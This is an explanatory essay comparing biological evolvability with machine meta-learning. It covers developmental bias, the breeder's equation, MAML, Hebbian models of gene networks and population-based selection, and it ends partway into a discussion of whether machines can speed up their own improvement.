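# Where the analogy between biological evolvability and machine meta-learning breaks down

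## What evolvability and meta-learning are

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that is useful to it. Meta-learning is training that improves a machine-learning system's ability to learn new tasks, by changing its starting weights, its architecture or its learning rule. The analogy is that a lineage can get better at adapting much as a program can get better at learning. Biologists have borrowed ideas from computer science to explain evolvability since at least the 1990s, and some writers on meta-learning describe it in terms of generations and lifetimes. The analogy also appears in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence could improve, and those arguments depend heavily on how closely the two processes resemble each other.

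### How genes become traits

Mutation, a random change in an organism's DNA, is the ultimate source of the differences that evolution by natural selection needs. Selection makes the genes behind some traits more common because organisms with those traits leave more offspring. It acts on bodies and behaviour, which mutations affect by changing the genes that influence development, the process that builds an organism. Biologists use the term genotype-phenotype map for how genes give rise to traits through development.

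The importance of this map became clear when people tried to evolve computer programs. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, recount an experiment that Friedberg published in 1959. Friedberg mutated the code of programs at random and selected among the results, but the mutations scrambled the programs' behaviour so thoroughly that selection had nothing to build on. In 1992 Koza succeeded with programs laid out as trees, whose branches the procedure could swap. Both methods used selection, but they differed in how a small change to the code affected what the program did.

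Biologists rarely encounter Friedberg's failure, because every living species already has a map that worked well enough. Wagner and Altenberg compare mutation to monkeys at typewriters, which are unlikely to produce a verse of Shakespeare but much likelier to do so than monkeys with pencils, because a typewriter can only print characters. Mutations can be just as blind and still occasionally produce something useful, if the map limits how they can change the organism.

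The same paper distinguishes variation from variability, terms that biologists often use interchangeably. Variation is the measurable differences that exist in a population now. Variability is the propensity to vary, much as solubility is a propensity sugar has even when it is dry. A population may show little variation today and still have a map that would produce plenty under new conditions.

Pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits, should make complex organisms harder to improve by mutation. If every gene influenced every trait, a mutation that improved the eye would probably damage something else, and this problem would grow with the number of parts. Wagner and Altenberg's answer is modularity, an arrangement in which a change to one part leaves most other parts alone. Their example is a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless*. In 1995 Halder and colleagues switched the gene on in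 the wrong tissues, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, with corneas, pigment and receptors that responded to light. The experiment changed where eyes formed on the fly but not how the parts within each eye were arranged.

*Evolvability* (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes possible long-run effects of loosening such links, or of failing to loosen them. The cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika feed in very different ways, possibly because a change in development let their upper and lower throat jaws move independently. Almost all mammals, by contrast, have seven neck vertebrae however long the neck, while the number in birds varies widely. One proposed reason is that mutations that would change the number in mammals cause harm elsewhere in the body.

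Modularity and evolvability are different properties, though. Pélabon and colleagues point out that when many genes affect many traits, each trait has more genes from which new variation can come. If those genes differ in their side effects, later mutations can compensate for the damage that earlier ones did. A lineage with no links between its traits might therefore be less evolvable than one with some.

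Developmental bias is the tendency of development to turn random mutations into some traits more often than others. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, studied biomorphs, the computer-drawn figures that Richard Dawkins used to show what selection can do with random mutations. They found that mutation was many orders of magnitude more likely to produce some biomorphs than others, and that the likely ones were mostly simple.

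Real animals show a comparable bias. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, measured it in one species of fly by comparing left and right wings. A fly's two wings share the same genes and environment, so differences between them reflect noise in development. They then compared this noise with the differences among 43 families of flies, which have been diverging for about 185 million years. The aspects of wing shape that differed most between left and right wings within the one species also differed most among the families, with a correlation of 0.87 across ten dimensions of shape.

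Mutation and chance alone would have made the families' wings diverge about ten thousand times more than they did, even in the dimensions with the least variation. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that flies could evolve only where development gave them variation. Rohner and Berger suspect that selection shaped both the developmental bias and the divergence, which would make the bias itself a product of evolution, though theorists dispute this.

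### The same bias can speed evolution or slow it

A small calculation shows what a bias of this kind does. The breeder's equation, in the form that handles several traits at once, predicts how far a population's average traits will shift in response to selection:

R = Gβ

Here β lists the pull of selection on each trait, that is, how much fitness changes when that trait alone changes. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries give the amount of such variation in each trait, and its other entries give the extent to which the traits vary together for genetic reasons. R is the resulting change in the averages. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, a textbook chapter, writes the two-trait case out in full:

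R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

R₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose the two traits are forelimb length and hind limb length, each with one unit of heritable variation. In one population the traits are independent, so G₁₂ is 0 and the matrix, row by row, is (1, 0; 0, 1). In another, the same genes tend to lengthen both pairs of limbs, with G₁₂ equal to 0.9, and the matrix is (1, 0.9; 0.9, 1).

| Selection β | Response with independent traits | Response with coupled traits |
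|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): both pairs longer | (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| (1, −1): forelimbs longer, hind limbs shorter | (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| (1, 0): forelimbs longer, hind limbs free to drift along | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |

The coupling nearly doubles the response when selection favors changing both traits in the same direction. When selection favors opposite changes, the two effects almost cancel (1 − 0.9 = 0.1), and the population changes at a tenth of the speed it would with independent traits. In the bottom row, selection acts only on the forelimbs, but the hind limbs change almost as fast. A breeder who wanted longer forelimbs and unchanged hind limbs would also have to select against longer hind limbs, with a strength of −0.9, and would then get 0.19 units of change in the forelimbs, compared with 1 in the uncoupled population.

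The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) uses limbs to explain how a link between traits can be useful. If an animal's limbs vary separately, growing taller takes several mutations, and animals with some limbs long and others short may be worse off. If the limbs vary together, a single mutation can be an improvement.

Biologists measure the part of the response that lies in the direction of selection. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, gives this measure as e(β) = βᵀGβ / |β|². The coupled population scores 1.9 in the favoured direction and 0.1 in the other; the independent population scores 1 in every direction. Both populations average 1 over all possible directions because, as *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies* notes, the average does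 not depend on genetic correlations. Coupling moves evolvability from some directions to others without adding any. Which population is more evolvable in practice therefore depends on the selection they face.

Wild populations behave this way too. The textbook chapter reports on 634 medium ground finches, a species of Darwin's finch, that researchers measured in 1976. Only 15 per cent survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds, deeper bills and, if anything, shorter bills, with gradients of 0.477 for weight, 0.528 for bill depth and −0.144 for bill length. Average bill length still rose from 10.63 to 10.95 in the next generation, because it had a genetic correlation of 0.95 with weight and 0.9 with bill depth and so increased along with them.

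The equation has a weakness that matters for evolvability in particular. G describes the variation in the population now, but not its variability, which is the variation that development could produce. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment on butterfly eyespots that is close to a laboratory version of the limb example. They studied the size of the spots and the balance of black and gold in them. The genetic correlations across pairs of spots were similar for the two traits, 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour, so the breeder's equation predicts similar results.

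For ten generations they selected some lines for matching change in two spots and others for opposite change. Matching change came quickly for both size and colour. Opposite change came just as readily for size, producing butterflies with combinations of large and small spots that the starting population had lacked, but it hardly occurred for colour. Allen and colleagues trace the difference to development. Each spot has its own signalling centre, which sets its size, whereas colour depends on how the surrounding tissue responds to the signal, and that response seems to be common to a large stretch of the wing. Size was therefore modular and colour was not, a difference the correlations did not reveal.

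G also changes as a population evolves, so the meaning of evolvability depends on the timescale. Over a few generations, according to Pélabon and colleagues, it depends mostly on the heritable variation already present. Over much longer periods, the genotype-phenotype map itself evolves. Over longer periods still, rare changes such as sexual reproduction and multicellular bodies made new kinds of variation possible. Short-term evolvability is modest in absolute terms. Across 2,656 published estimates, the median trait would change by 0.37 per cent per generation under selection as strong as selection on fitness itself, and would take 187 generations to double.

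### Learning in two loops

A neural network has a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written here as θ. The loss L measures the network's error, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The training program moves θ a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process. This method, called gradient descent, on its own produces a network that is good at the task it trained on.

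Meta-learning puts this process inside another. The inner loop adapts to one task; the outer loop changes how the inner loop adapts. A clean statement of the idea comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Their method, MAML, is by now a piece of history, but its two lines of mathematics still show the structure better than most later systems do. For each task i, the inner loop takes a step from the shared starting point θ, using a handful of training examples:

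θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

where α is the size of the step. The outer loop then chooses the starting point so as to

minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

with the loss now measured on examples of task i that the inner loop did not see. The sum runs over many tasks. What gets scored is θ′ᵢ, the network after it has adapted, while what gets changed is θ, the network before. To make that change the outer loop has to work out how a shift in the starting point would alter the result of the inner step, so it takes a gradient through a gradient.

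Finn and colleagues hold out data at two levels. Within each task, they use some examples for adapting and others for scoring, which keeps the outer loop from rewarding mere memorization. After training, they test the procedure on entire tasks that were not used in training.

An example with one parameter shows how much MAML's result can differ from that of ordinary training. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ², so its best answer is θ = 0, and task B has the loss 4.5(θ − 1)², so its best answer is θ = 1. For simplicity, let the loss be the same on all of a task's examples. Ordinary training on both tasks together settles at θ = 0.9, close to B's answer, because the same error produces a larger loss on B. But because B's loss is steeper, one step of gradient descent with α = 0.1 covers nine tenths of the distance to B's answer and only one tenth of the distance to A's. MAML starts at θ = 0.1,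 close to A's answer, because the inner loop can cover most of the distance to B's.

| Starting point | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9 (ordinary training) | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| θ = 0.1 (MAML) | 3.65 | 0.04 |

MAML's starting point performs eight times worse before any gradient steps and eight times better after one. Current performance is therefore different from the ability to improve, and a procedure that scores only current performance will not reliably find starting points that improve well. Biologists face the same problem with evolvability, since natural selection has no obvious way to favor a lineage for adaptations it has not yet made.

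The outer objective is the quantity that determines which changes the outer loop keeps. In MAML it is an explicit formula, but it can also be implicit. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, observes that an outer loop needs only a rule for making changes between one training run and the next, whether or not anyone can say what the rule maximises. The choice of objective still affects which networks the outer loop favours. MAML scores the network at the end of its adaptation. A variant called MAML++ adds up the network's scores during adaptation, and so favours networks that are never very bad at any stage.

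An outer loop can change more than the starting weights. It can change the learning rule, whether by adjusting the step size α or by replacing gradient descent with a learned update rule, which researchers were trying by the early 1990s. It can also change the architecture, the pattern of connections among the network's units, and engineers can automate the search for a good one. Architecture has a large effect because it can build in assumptions that the network would otherwise have to learn from data. The wiring of a convolutional network, for instance, builds in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

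Some systems adapt without changing their weights. Before MAML, researchers had trained networks with a form of memory on many tasks, so that the networks adjusted to a new task as they read examples of it. Large language models do something similar on a far greater scale. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a model given a few words of an invented code with their translations may translate the next word correctly, but it loses this skill in a new session without the examples. The ability can come from training the model to predict text, without an explicit outer objective like MAML's.

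### Two comparisons under one name

These loops can map onto biology in two ways. In the lineage comparison, mutation and selection are the inner loop, and change in how variation is produced is the outer loop. A population adapts to its present environment, and over a much longer time its genotype-phenotype map also changes, which speeds up or slows down later adaptation. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses this comparison when it matches past environments to a machine's training data and future environments to its test data. A lineage whose development had become too closely fitted to past conditions would be like a network that had memorised its training examples. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) expresses the idea as an analogy, in which evolvability is to evolution as generalisation is to learning.

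In the lifetime comparison, an animal's learning during life is the inner loop and evolution is the outer loop. A young animal starts with a brain its genes helped build and learns from experience, while evolution changes the starting brain over generations. One consequence is known as the Baldwin effect. When the young must learn a skill to survive, selection favours those who learn it faster. Grimmer builds on this comparison and derives a MAML++-style objective from a simple model in which every failure carries a chance of death.

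| Part of the process | MAML | Lineage comparison | Lifetime comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Gradient steps on one task | Mutation and selection in one environment | Learning during one life |
| What the inner loop changes | Weights, from θ to θ′ | Genes, and through them traits | The brain, and through it behaviour |
| Outer loop | Updates to θ across many tasks | Change in how variation is produced | Mutation and selection over generations |
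| What the outer loop changes | The starting weights | The genotype-phenotype map | The brain's starting state and its ways of learning |
| Outer objective | Loss after adapting, on held-out examples | None that is explicit | Survival and reproduction |
| Test of success | New tasks | New environments | New situations within a life |

The lineage column fits less well. MAML keeps its two loops separate by computing θ′, scoring it, discarding it and returning to θ. In a lineage, both loops change the same genome, and one mutation can alter both a trait and how later mutations affect that trait. The outer objective also fits less well. Biologists use the term second-order selection for selection that favours a trait for its effect on later adaptation rather than its immediate effect on fitness, and they disagree about how often it happens. If it is rare, a lineage's map may still improve, but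 as a by-product of selection for other things.

The lifetime comparison has a clearer boundary, because each animal starts afresh. It raises a different question, which is whether acquired learning (what an individual or a model learns after its starting state is set) can be passed on. A trained network can be copied with everything it has learned, whereas an animal's offspring inherit genes and have to learn most of the rest again.

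People often confuse the two comparisons, which is easy to do because "evolution" names the inner loop in the lineage comparison and the outer loop in the lifetime comparison. For example, someone might argue that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build brains that learn quickly, and that engineers who can rewrite a learning algorithm in an afternoon will go much faster. This argument is about the outer loop of the lifetime comparison. Evidence that fly wings vary in useful ways neither supports nor weakens the argument, because that evidence concerns how populations generate variation, and a population can get better at generating variation without any animal in it learning anything.

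Another pairing changes the machine side of the analogy instead. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* matches gradient descent with evolution and in-context learning with human learning, starting from the ways gradient descent differs from how people learn. A language model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than any person reads, and fine-tuning it on one skill can severely damage its performance on another, whereas people learn from a few examples and rarely lose one skill by acquiring a second. A slow, resource-intensive process that packs a huge body of experience into a starting state looks more like evolution. Buckman admits that this pairing is also imperfect, because a language model at the start of a session can already do far more than a newborn baby. Gradient descent is the outer loop in this pairing, but MAML also uses it in the inner loop,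 so "gradient descent" is as ambiguous as "evolution" and readers have to check which loop a writer means.

Much of the interest in evolvability and meta-learning comes from the possibility that the rate of improvement could itself rise over time. Three views of the analogy compete. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argues that evolution is itself a learning process that can use past experience to direct later change. A second view is that much of the analogy holds, but machines can change what evolution had to leave fixed, including the method of improvement. The third, sceptical view is that human evolution tells us little about the pace of AI, because whatever made human abilities rise so suddenly may have no counterpart in how engineers train machines.

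## The view that evolution is itself a learning process

Natural selection keeps whatever works now, so it is hard to see how it could prepare a lineage for conditions it has not yet met. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) find the same difficulty in three parts of biology. Development would have to produce variation that is useful in future environments. Ecosystems would have to become well organised although nothing selects one ecosystem over another. Single cells would have to give rise to bodies that selection can improve, before any bodies exist. They write that the conventional answer in each case is that this cannot happen.

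Watson and Szathmáry think learning theory offers a better answer, because it explains how a process that makes only small adjustments can use past experience to do well later. A program trained on handwriting samples can read a new person's handwriting without foresight, because it has picked up regularities in the samples that also hold in the new case. In their opinion, evolution can do the same, and they base this on mathematical results linking evolution and learning. The results on development concern evolvability directly and belong to the lineage comparison, in which mutation and selection are the inner loop.

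### How selection comes to follow Hebb's rule

Genes switch one another on and off through the proteins they encode, and biologists call the web of these influences a gene regulatory network. Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, studied how selection changes such a network, and later papers from the same group build on their model. The genome in it has two parts. G is a list of starting levels, one per gene, and B is a table of links, in which bᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i. Development starts with the traits P equal to G and then repeats one step ten times:

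P(t+1) = P(t) + tanh(B·P(t)) − 0.2·P(t)

The middle term adds up the influence of every gene on every other, and tanh keeps the total within bounds. The last term is decay. If B is all zeros, each gene controls only its own trait.

An environment is a target S that lists, for each trait, whether a high value (+1) or a low one (−1) is best. Fitness rises as the adult traits come closer to the target. Now suppose a mutation changes the link bᵢⱼ by a small amount δ. In one step of development, this adds about δ·Pⱼ to trait i, so fitness changes in proportion to

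δ · Sᵢ · Pⱼ

Selection keeps the mutation if this product is positive. In the model, mutations to the links are thousands of times smaller than mutations to G, so by the time the links have changed much, G has already brought each trait to the side that the environment favours. Pⱼ then has the same sign as Sⱼ, and the changes that selection keeps follow the pattern

Δbᵢⱼ ∝ Sᵢ · Sⱼ

This has the same form as Hebb's rule, which Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 for the brain and which says that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. The derivation does not depend on the future. Each change to a link spreads because it makes present organisms slightly fitter, and as a side effect it causes later mutations to affect the two traits together.

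The earlier limb example shows what a lineage could store in this way. A lineage might have three traits, forelimb length, hind limb length and fur thickness, and spend equal time in three environments.

| Environment | Forelimbs | Hind limbs | Fur | Push on the link between the limbs | Push on the links between limbs and fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | +1 | +1 |
| B | + | + | − | +1 | −1 |
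| C | − | − | + | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | | | +3 | −1 |

Links let the genome record which traits went together. Without them, it could hold only one set of traits, which each new environment would overwrite. A mutation that lengthens the forelimbs will now tend to lengthen the hind limbs too. The lineage has also acquired a weaker link between long limbs and thin fur, but only because two of the three environments happened to favor either long limbs with thin fur or short limbs with thick fur. If the next environment favors short limbs and thin fur, that link will get in the way.

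*The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* supports the basic mechanism with a separate simulation, in which traits came to mutate together if their best values shifted together, but not if those values shifted independently.

### Generalising from past environments, and over-fitting to them

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, showed that simulated populations can do more than remember. They evolved logic circuits of up to twelve gates, in populations of 5,000 over 100,000 generations. A typical goal was to compute (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The goal stayed fixed for some populations and changed every 20 generations for others, always by swapping one part, such as replacing an XOR with an EQ, which is true when its inputs match. They made the same comparison with RNA molecules, where the goal was a given folded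 shape and the changes to it swapped a hairpin for an open loop.

Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could adapt to a switch in goal with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Populations that had evolved with a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt when it changed. The populations with changing goals had evolved what Parter and colleagues call genetic triggers, positions in the genome where one mutation flips a whole part of the circuit or molecule from one working state to another.

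This could be memory alone, so they also had the two kinds of population compete, in equal numbers, on goals that neither had seen. When the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal populations took over in about 75 per cent of the circuit runs and 68 per cent of the RNA runs. When one part was new, they won about 70 per cent of the circuit runs but showed no clear advantage in the RNA runs. When the goal was a random function, the two kinds of circuit were equally likely to win. The advantage therefore depends on new goals sharing the structure of earlier ones, and any trained network has the same limitation.

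The changing-goal populations adapted faster than the others, even though they contained less genetic variation. Their advantage came from what each genome could readily mutate into, which Wagner and Altenberg call variability to distinguish it from variation. The adaptable circuits used more gates than they needed, and when Parter and colleagues kept the goal fixed and imposed even a small fitness penalty for extra gates, the adaptability decayed within a few tens of generations.

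Kouvaris and colleagues used the network model to test when this kind of learning fails. Their targets were eight insect-like bodies, each a different combination of four features, such as antennae and forewings, with four traits per feature. The population was exposed to only three of the eight. They then filled G with random values and tallied the resulting bodies to see which ones development now tended to produce.

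How often the environment changed had a large effect on what the network learned. When it changed every two generations, the network settled on a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network learned only the first target. At 40,000 generations per environment, the network produced all three targets, and occasionally three other bodies that it had never been selected to make. It did not produce the full set of eight at any switching rate.

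The reason was over-fitting, which in machine learning means fitting the chance details of the training examples instead of the general pattern. As the simulation ran, the network's match to the three past environments kept improving, but its match to the full set of eight improved at first and then got worse. Kouvaris and colleagues tried biological counterparts of three standard remedies for over-fitting.

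| Condition during evolution | Counterpart in machine learning | Effect on the match to all eight bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | Plain training | Improves, then gets worse |
| Random noise in the targets | Training on noisy data | Gets worse later, but still gets worse |
| Fitness cost on the square of each link | L2 regularisation | Stays near its best, with part of the set still out of reach |
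| Fitness cost on the size of each link | L1 regularisation | Becomes perfect |

In the limb example, the strong link of +3 reflected something real, and the weak links of −1 reflected coincidence. A penalty on the square of each link shrinks them all in proportion, perhaps to +1.5 and −0.5, so the coincidental links remain. A penalty on the size of each link moves them all toward zero by the same amount, which leaves +2 and 0. The researchers explain their result in much the same way. Features shared by all the environments produce strong correlations, features peculiar to particular environments produce weak ones, and the penalty removes the weak ones. If the penalty is too high, it removes all the correlations and the network learns nothing.

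The researchers derived these predictions from learning theory and then confirmed them in the evolutionary model. But the eight bodies were made of features that vary independently, which is the case where an L1 cost should work best. A lineage whose traits depended on one another in more complex ways would benefit less from it.

A penalty on complexity also had opposite effects in the two studies, destroying evolvability in the circuits of Parter and colleagues and producing it in the networks of Kouvaris and colleagues. The likely reason is that the circuits' goal had stopped changing, so spare gates added to the penalty and no longer brought any benefit. In the networks, the environment kept changing, and the benefit of links that were useful in every environment continued to outweigh the penalty. Simplicity seems to help future adaptation only while conditions keep varying.

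### Finding better peaks

Both studies relied on families of goals that researchers had designed to share parts. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* drops that assumption. Its networks have a hundred genes, and fitness depends on many interactions between pairs of traits, so the best value of one trait depends on the values of others. Biologists call such a fitness landscape rugged, meaning that it has many local peaks. These are bodies that no small change can improve, although much better bodies exist.

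In each episode of the simulation, the population climbed to a local peak. The program then gave G new random values but kept the links B, to represent a period in which the traits drift without selection. The population then climbed again from a different starting point. In one version, the traits were the pixels of a picture of concentric squares, and fitness was higher when more neighbouring pixels related to each other as they do in the picture. Only the picture and its negative satisfy all of these relations.

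Early episodes ended in patchworks, with areas that were right in themselves but clashed at their borders. By the end of each episode, selection had strengthened the links that fitted the latest peak. These changes added up where peaks agreed and cancelled where they disagreed. After a few hundred episodes, the table of links closely resembled the table of interactions that defined the landscape. Links between distant pixels then formed that matched the whole picture, even though the population had not yet reached it. After 1,600 episodes, evolution with these links found the best possible body from all 1,000 random starting points, while evolution without any links never found it in 1,000 attempts.

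This is a stronger result than faster adaptation, because the population reached bodies it would not otherwise have reached. The gain was smaller in a second version, where the interactions were random and no body could satisfy them all, so there was less consistent structure to learn. In that version, the evolved links mostly made the population more likely to reach peaks that evolution without links also sometimes found.

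The procedure resembles MAML more closely than a real lineage does, because it discards G after each episode and keeps B. In nature, only a long enough period of drift would separate G from B in this way.

### One objective for evolvability and meta-learning

The network models don't need competition between lineages, because they follow a single average genotype and accept any immediately beneficial mutation. Frans and Witkowski (2021) take a different approach in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, arguing that evolvability and meta-learning share the objective of performance after a set of learning steps. For a genome, this is the expected fitness of its descendants after some number of generations.

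They claim that a large population in a changing environment pursues this objective without anyone computing it. In their algorithm, every genome holds a share of the population. Each generation, all the shares shrink, but those of less fit genomes shrink faster, and a genome disappears when its share falls below one thousandth. The remaining genomes together produce 1,000 mutated offspring, in proportion to their shares. This lets a genome that is mediocre today but has good offspring last long enough for the offspring to matter. They compare this algorithm with a greedy version that keeps only the fittest genome in each generation.

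In the simplest test, a genome is two numbers, X and R. Fitness equals X, but X mutates by a random amount multiplied by 1.05 to the power R, so R sets the size of the mutations. In the population version, R rose steadily even though it didn't affect a genome's own fitness, and fitness rose faster over time. In the greedy version, R showed no trend. Fitness gains accelerated partly because the test puts no limit on X or on how large a useful mutation can be.

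The next test placed genomes on a grid where only certain evenly spaced squares conferred any fitness, and the amounts changed every ten generations. Each genome carried sixteen numbers that determined how far away its offspring would land. The population evolved to leave most offspring where they were and send some 9 to 10 units away, the distance to the nearest other squares that conferred fitness. When the fitness values never changed, the same algorithm produced genomes that hardly mutated. This still fits the shared objective, since descendants in a static world do best by staying put, but pursuing that objective can therefore reduce a lineage's ability to adapt.

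In the last test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. During evolution, the target moved every 50 generations, except in one version that kept it fixed. Frans and Witkowski then gave each kind of genome a new target and 50 generations to adapt. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting genomes | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Population, moving target | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Population, fixed target | −5.20 | −5.20 |
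| Greedy version | −10.84 | −34.59 |
| No selection | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| Untrained | −2.24 | −9.98 |

Genomes evolved with a moving target had by far the best average score, but the best single score came from genomes with no training at all. Evolution had restricted the mutations of the evolved genomes, which protected their offspring from bad changes but also put the very best solution out of reach. "Performance after learning" is therefore not a definite objective until we specify whether every descendant must do well or only one must be excellent, since the two criteria rank the genomes differently. Experiments with bacteria provide evidence on whether competition between lineages favours evolvability outside simulations.

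### Broader versions of the claim

Some writers extend the analogy from selection to development. In *What does evolution make?*, Hartl and Levin review work that treats the genome as a generative model. In machine learning, a generative model is a compact set of numbers from which a program can produce many examples of a kind, such as pictures of faces. On this view, cells compute the body from the genome rather than reading off a list of traits. Because they respond to their circumstances as they do this, they can often still build a working body after a disturbance. This fits the network models, in which B shapes what development does with whatever G it receives. The view organises what biologists know about development, but it gives no particular figure for how evolvable a lineage should be.

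*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) goes further and derives natural selection itself from the dynamics of learning. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that many biological networks, from metabolism to ecosystems, can store patterns and generalise from them without selection, and that selection may sometimes only preserve what such a network has already found. If so, the equivalence between selection and Hebb's rule would account for only part of what lineages learn.

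*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) offers the most testable extension of this view. As researchers add parameters to a neural network, its error on new data first falls, then rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Statisticians used to expect only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in its data and a model with too many memorises the noise. The error peaks where the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. At that point, essentially one solution fits the data, and it has to fit the noise as well. A much larger network has many solutions that fit, and training tends to arrive at simple ones that also work on new data.

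Frank applies double descent to genomes, treating regulatory links as parameters and past environments as training data. He predicts that yeast should generalise better than bacteria, because its gene regulation is more complex, and that multicellular organisms should generalise better than either. Double descent also occurs as training continues, so he expects old regulatory circuits to generalise better than recently evolved ones. The "great leap" of his title is the point at which a lineage shifts from accumulating narrow solutions to accumulating broad ones.

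### Does the bias towards simplicity carry over?

Frank reports no new data, so these remain predictions, and an existing result makes them less certain. The networks of Kouvaris and colleagues had sixteen traits and therefore 256 possible links, while their three training targets contained only 48 values in total. By this count, the networks were already well past the point where Frank expects generalisation to improve. Yet without noise or a penalty on links they over-fitted, and nine million generations brought no second fall in error. Frank holds that biology penalises complexity only weakly, which would make this unpenalised run the relevant one. Having more links than data was evidently not enough to prevent over-fitting, but this does not refute Frank, because the researchers never varied the size of the network, and a far larger one might have behaved differently.

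A comparison of yeast with bacteria would be hard to interpret because the two differ in population size, habitat and many other ways besides network size. Comparing old and new circuits within one species would be a cleaner test, if biologists could expose both to conditions the lineage had never encountered and judge which responded more appropriately.

One explanation Frank gives for why large networks arrive at simple solutions is that these solutions occupy larger regions of parameter space, so a search is more likely to find them. This should also hold for mutation, which needs no gradient to land in a large region more often than in a small one. The bias towards simple biomorphs that Martin and colleagues found is an example.

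But a simple body is different from a general solution. A circuit can generalise only if the rule connecting conditions to responses is simple, and a preference for large regions does not guarantee that. The logic circuits of Parter and colleagues are a counterexample. Under a fixed goal, the populations moved towards the middle of the large set of genomes that all do the same job, where they were well protected against harmful mutations but worse at adapting to new goals.

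The other explanation concerns the path that training takes. Gradient descent follows the steepest slope, whereas the heritable variation in a population turns it away from that slope, as the breeder's equation showed. Proofs about where gradient descent ends up therefore do not automatically apply to a population. Frank infers that they do from the premise that natural selection is a learning algorithm, but that premise is too general to support the inference.

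The network models raise a similar doubt. Much of their mathematics was borrowed from neural networks, so some resemblance to learning was bound to follow. *How to fit in*, a study of how cells take on different roles, objects that several of the usual assumptions do not suit real genes. For instance, a gene product cannot have a negative concentration. The study repeats the modelling with more realistic networks and finds that cells can still sometimes respond correctly to conditions missing from their evolutionary past. The resemblance is therefore not merely a product of the borrowed assumptions, though cells respond correctly less consistently than the earlier results suggested.

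### The same rule at different speeds

Even if the mathematics carries over completely, it does not determine how fast a lineage learns. Hebb's rule is Δbᵢⱼ = η·Sᵢ·Sⱼ, and it does not specify the learning rate η. In *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, the links took 1,600 episodes of 5,000 generations to evolve, or eight million generations. That many generations would take about 300 years for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes and 200 million years for animals with a generation time of 25 years.

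Mutation and selection climb the same slope as gradient descent and could produce the same gene network, but each step achieves much less on average. A hundred-gene network has 10,000 possible links. Gradient descent calculates which way to move each link and moves them all at once. A mutation that nudges all the links at random moves the network almost entirely in irrelevant directions, and half the time it makes the network worse and selection discards it. For small steps, the average gain is about 0.4/√10,000, or 0.4 per cent, of the gain from a gradient step of the same length. Trying a thousand such mutants at once and keeping the best raises this only to about 3 per cent.

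Changes to the genotype-phenotype map have a further disadvantage. *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* points out that each individual has only one genotype. The range of bodies that its map could produce from other genotypes therefore ordinarily affects selection only through many generations of descendants. Szathmáry's own work also shows that processes of the same general form can differ in efficiency. In *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, de Vladar and Szathmáry (2015) modelled a brain that copies and selects patterns of activity while its connections change by Hebb's rule, and found that this combination searched more efficiently than mutation and selection did.

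Hebb's rule describes links between genes and connections between neurons equally well, even though offspring inherit only the links between genes.

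## The view that machines can change what evolution had to leave fixed

In the network models, selection changes the links between genes but not the rule that selection follows. Supporters of the second view argue that machines will improve faster because they can also rewrite the process by which they improve.

### A search that runs in the background

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in a 2008 essay, available on the website Read the Sequences as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He separates the products of a search, such as cats and butterflies, from the search itself. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that built it. Each adaptation makes others possible, but natural selection itself stays the same. He calls it a "protected interpreter", meaning a program that runs other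 programs and that they cannot change.

Evolution can still speed up under these conditions. In Yudkowsky's account, the search applies roughly constant pressure, but its products appear at an accelerating rate because good designs tend to lie near better ones. He compares this to someone who leaps from island to island, finding better islands along the way, but whose legs stay the same. A few inventions (cells, DNA and sexual recombination) did improve the search itself, and evolution sped up after each one. Biologists organise the history of life around these events, which he takes as a sign of how powerful and rare they were.

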